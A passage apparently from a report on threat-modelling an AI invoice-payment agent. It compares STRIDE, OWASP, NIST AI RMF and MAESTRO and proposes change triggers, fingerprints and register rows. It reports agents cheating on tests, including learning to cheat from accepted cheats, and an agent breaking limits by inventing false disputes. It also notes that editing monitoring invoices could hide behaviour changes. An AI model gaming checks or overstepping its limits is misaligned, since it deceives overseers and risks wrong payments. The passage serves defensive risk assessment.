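Two models with nearly the same name can behave differently. According to Gray Swan's figures, Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. A new version can also be an improvement, as Faisal's figures for Claude Opus 5 (14.1%) and Opus 5.5 (4.1%) suggest. Whether a model change makes the agent better or worse, the old test results no longer describe it.

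An agent's behaviour can change without any change to the model. In one of Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had earlier seen an empty record. These numbers won't carry over to the invoice agent, because it doesn't work in a team and Vaid's tasks rewarded work that passed visible tests. But notes about past invoices are also earlier context, and the agent could learn from them to repeat a shortcut that a clerk once let through.

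All three frameworks allow for change in principle. Analysts repeat STRIDE when the design changes, but a new model version doesn't look like a design change. OWASP's ASI04 and ASI06 cover altered tools and false memories, but mostly those caused by an attacker. The AI RMF comes closest to handling change well, with monitoring under Measure 2.4 and change management under Manage 4.1, but it leaves each organisation to decide which changes matter. The company should therefore write down which changes require a new risk assessment.

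| Change | How the company notices | What it repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Notice from the provider; a daily run of 50 fixed invoices | All tests of the model |
| The agent's instructions | A changed fingerprint | The fixed attacks and the 1,000 past invoices |
| A tool, its description or its permissions | A changed fingerprint | STRIDE for that tool and its flows, then the fixed attacks |
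| Memory | A fixed date each month | 200 past invoices, with and without the notes |
| Payment limits and other gateway rules | The gateway's change record | Gateway tests, and every register row that depends on the rule |
| The work itself | Scans, foreign invoices or approvals up by a quarter | The statement of purpose, then the tests it affects |

The daily run is meant to detect changes that a provider may make to a model without changing its name. A model's answers can vary from one run to the next, so the company should first run the 50 invoices for two weeks to learn how much variation is normal.

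For the memory test, the company runs the same 200 past invoices through the agent twice, once with its current notes and once with none. If the agent decides eight of them differently, a clerk reviews those eight and the notes involved. The comparison separates the effect of the notes from that of the model, though a few differences will be due to chance. The company can estimate how many by running a sample twice with no notes.

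The gateway can use fingerprints to enforce some of the triggers. It already checks the fingerprints of tool descriptions, and it should also check those of the agent's instructions and refuse all payments if either has changed. A company in a hurry will be tempted to approve a new fingerprint without repeating the tests, so the person who changed the instructions shouldn't be able to approve the new fingerprint.

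If every trigger led to a full review, the team would soon stop reporting changes. Suppose a full review takes 40 hours and a small one takes three. Fourteen changes a year would take 560 hours if all of them got full reviews, but 116 hours if two got full reviews and twelve got small ones.

### Four more rows

These rows continue the register. The codes are the nearest available, and "None" means that no entry fits well.

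| No. | Component and risk | STRIDE | OWASP | AI RMF | Control | Test | Owner | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Model: the agent breaks a limit without instruction | E | ASI10 | Manage 2.4 | Only clerks open disputes; a freeze switch in the gateway | 100 tasks with no honest solution | Head of accounts | Reduce, then accept the rest |
| 12 | Gateway: permitted steps lead to a wrong payment | None | ASI02 | Measure 2.6 | Confirmed accounts; linked corrections | 20 harmful sequences | Head of IT | Fix before release |
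| 13 | Clerks: approvals become automatic | None | ASI09 | Map 3.5 | No more decisions than clerks have time for | Ten planted errors a month | Head of accounts | Let payments wait |
| 14 | Whole agent: behaviour changes after the review | None | None | Manage 4.1 | Written triggers; fingerprints | Daily 50 invoices; monthly memory test | Head of IT | Stop payments until the tests pass |

Row 13 affects most of the other rows. When a new control would send items to a clerk, the head of accounts should add the number of decisions it requires to the monthly total before the finance director accepts it.

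### Whether MAESTRO fills the gaps

Some security specialists would use a different method for these problems, such as MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome), which Huang (2025) introduced in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*. Huang argues that STRIDE is a good starting point but handles poorly unpredictable agents, goals that drift from their purpose, and interactions between agents.

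With MAESTRO, an analyst divides the system into seven layers and looks for threats in each. The layers are foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem, where agents interact with users and other software. In the invoice agent, the hosted model belongs to the foundation models layer, the document index and memory to data operations, and the controller to agent frameworks.

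The earlier analysis missed attacks on test results and monitoring data, which Huang lists under the evaluation layer. The invoice agent's diagram doesn't include its test invoices or its monthly monitoring sheet, because the company created both later. Someone who could edit the 50 daily invoices could hide a change in the agent's behaviour. The company should protect those files as carefully as the log.

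MAESTRO helps less with the four gaps themselves. Huang mentions misaligned goals, but the example is a corrupted trading agent that maximises losses, and many of the threats listed under the layers start with an attacker. An analyst could go through those threats without thinking of the 40 false disputes. The layers mostly describe software, so an overworked clerk has no obvious place in them. Continuous monitoring, one of the method's principles, would help with change after the review, but the company would still have to choose the triggers.

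The evidence for MAESTRO is thin. In *Securing Agentic AI*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) applied it to a prototype agent that monitors a computer network. They then attacked the agent in two ways, by replaying network traffic to overload it and by altering the log file that served as its memory. Both attacks delayed the agent's updates and increased its computing load. Zambare and colleagues concluded that MAESTRO is workable in practice.

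The experiment shows that the prototype was vulnerable, but not that MAESTRO finds more threats than other methods, because Zambare and colleagues didn't give the same system to a group using STRIDE or count the threats that MAESTRO missed. The paper criticises STRIDE for failing to model agents' reasoning and emergent behaviour, yet its two attacks are denial of service and tampering with a data store, both of which a STRIDE analyst would have asked about.

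Until someone does, MAESTRO is best used as an extra list of questions after the diagram and the OWASP lists. Answering them for a single agent might take an afternoon. A company with ten agents that exchange messages would have more reason to try the whole method, since many of the threats Huang lists involve agents impersonating or manipulating each other.

### The case for using the existing frameworks better

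An experienced assessor could make a good case that these risks call for more careful use of the existing rows and methods, not new ones. Vuksan (2026), a founder of the security company ReversingLabs, argues in the opinion piece *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* that nearly all of the year's agent incidents ran through the software supply chain. Both OWASP lists have an entry for that. ReversingLabs sells supply-chain security, so Vuksan has an interest in this reading, but unintended openings also appear in TechTarget's account. Replit's separation of test and live databases is ordinary engineering, and the October 2026 guidance builds on least privilege and NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework.

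The reply is strongest for sequences of permitted steps. Accounts departments have long had one person enter a new bank account and another confirm it, because dishonest employees can combine permitted steps too. An auditor would probably have suggested the rule about confirmed accounts without knowing STRIDE. Going through the register with its auditor for an hour could help the company more than adopting a fourth security framework.

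It is weaker for the other three problems. An assessor can file the false disputes under ASI10, but only after thinking of them, which is the hard part. The STRIDE-based method in Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues' case missed even prompt injection, which is far better known than an agent that invents disputes. A careful assessor could also find every approval in the register justified and still miss the overload, which appears only in the total. Nor can care during the first review reveal what a model released six months later will do.
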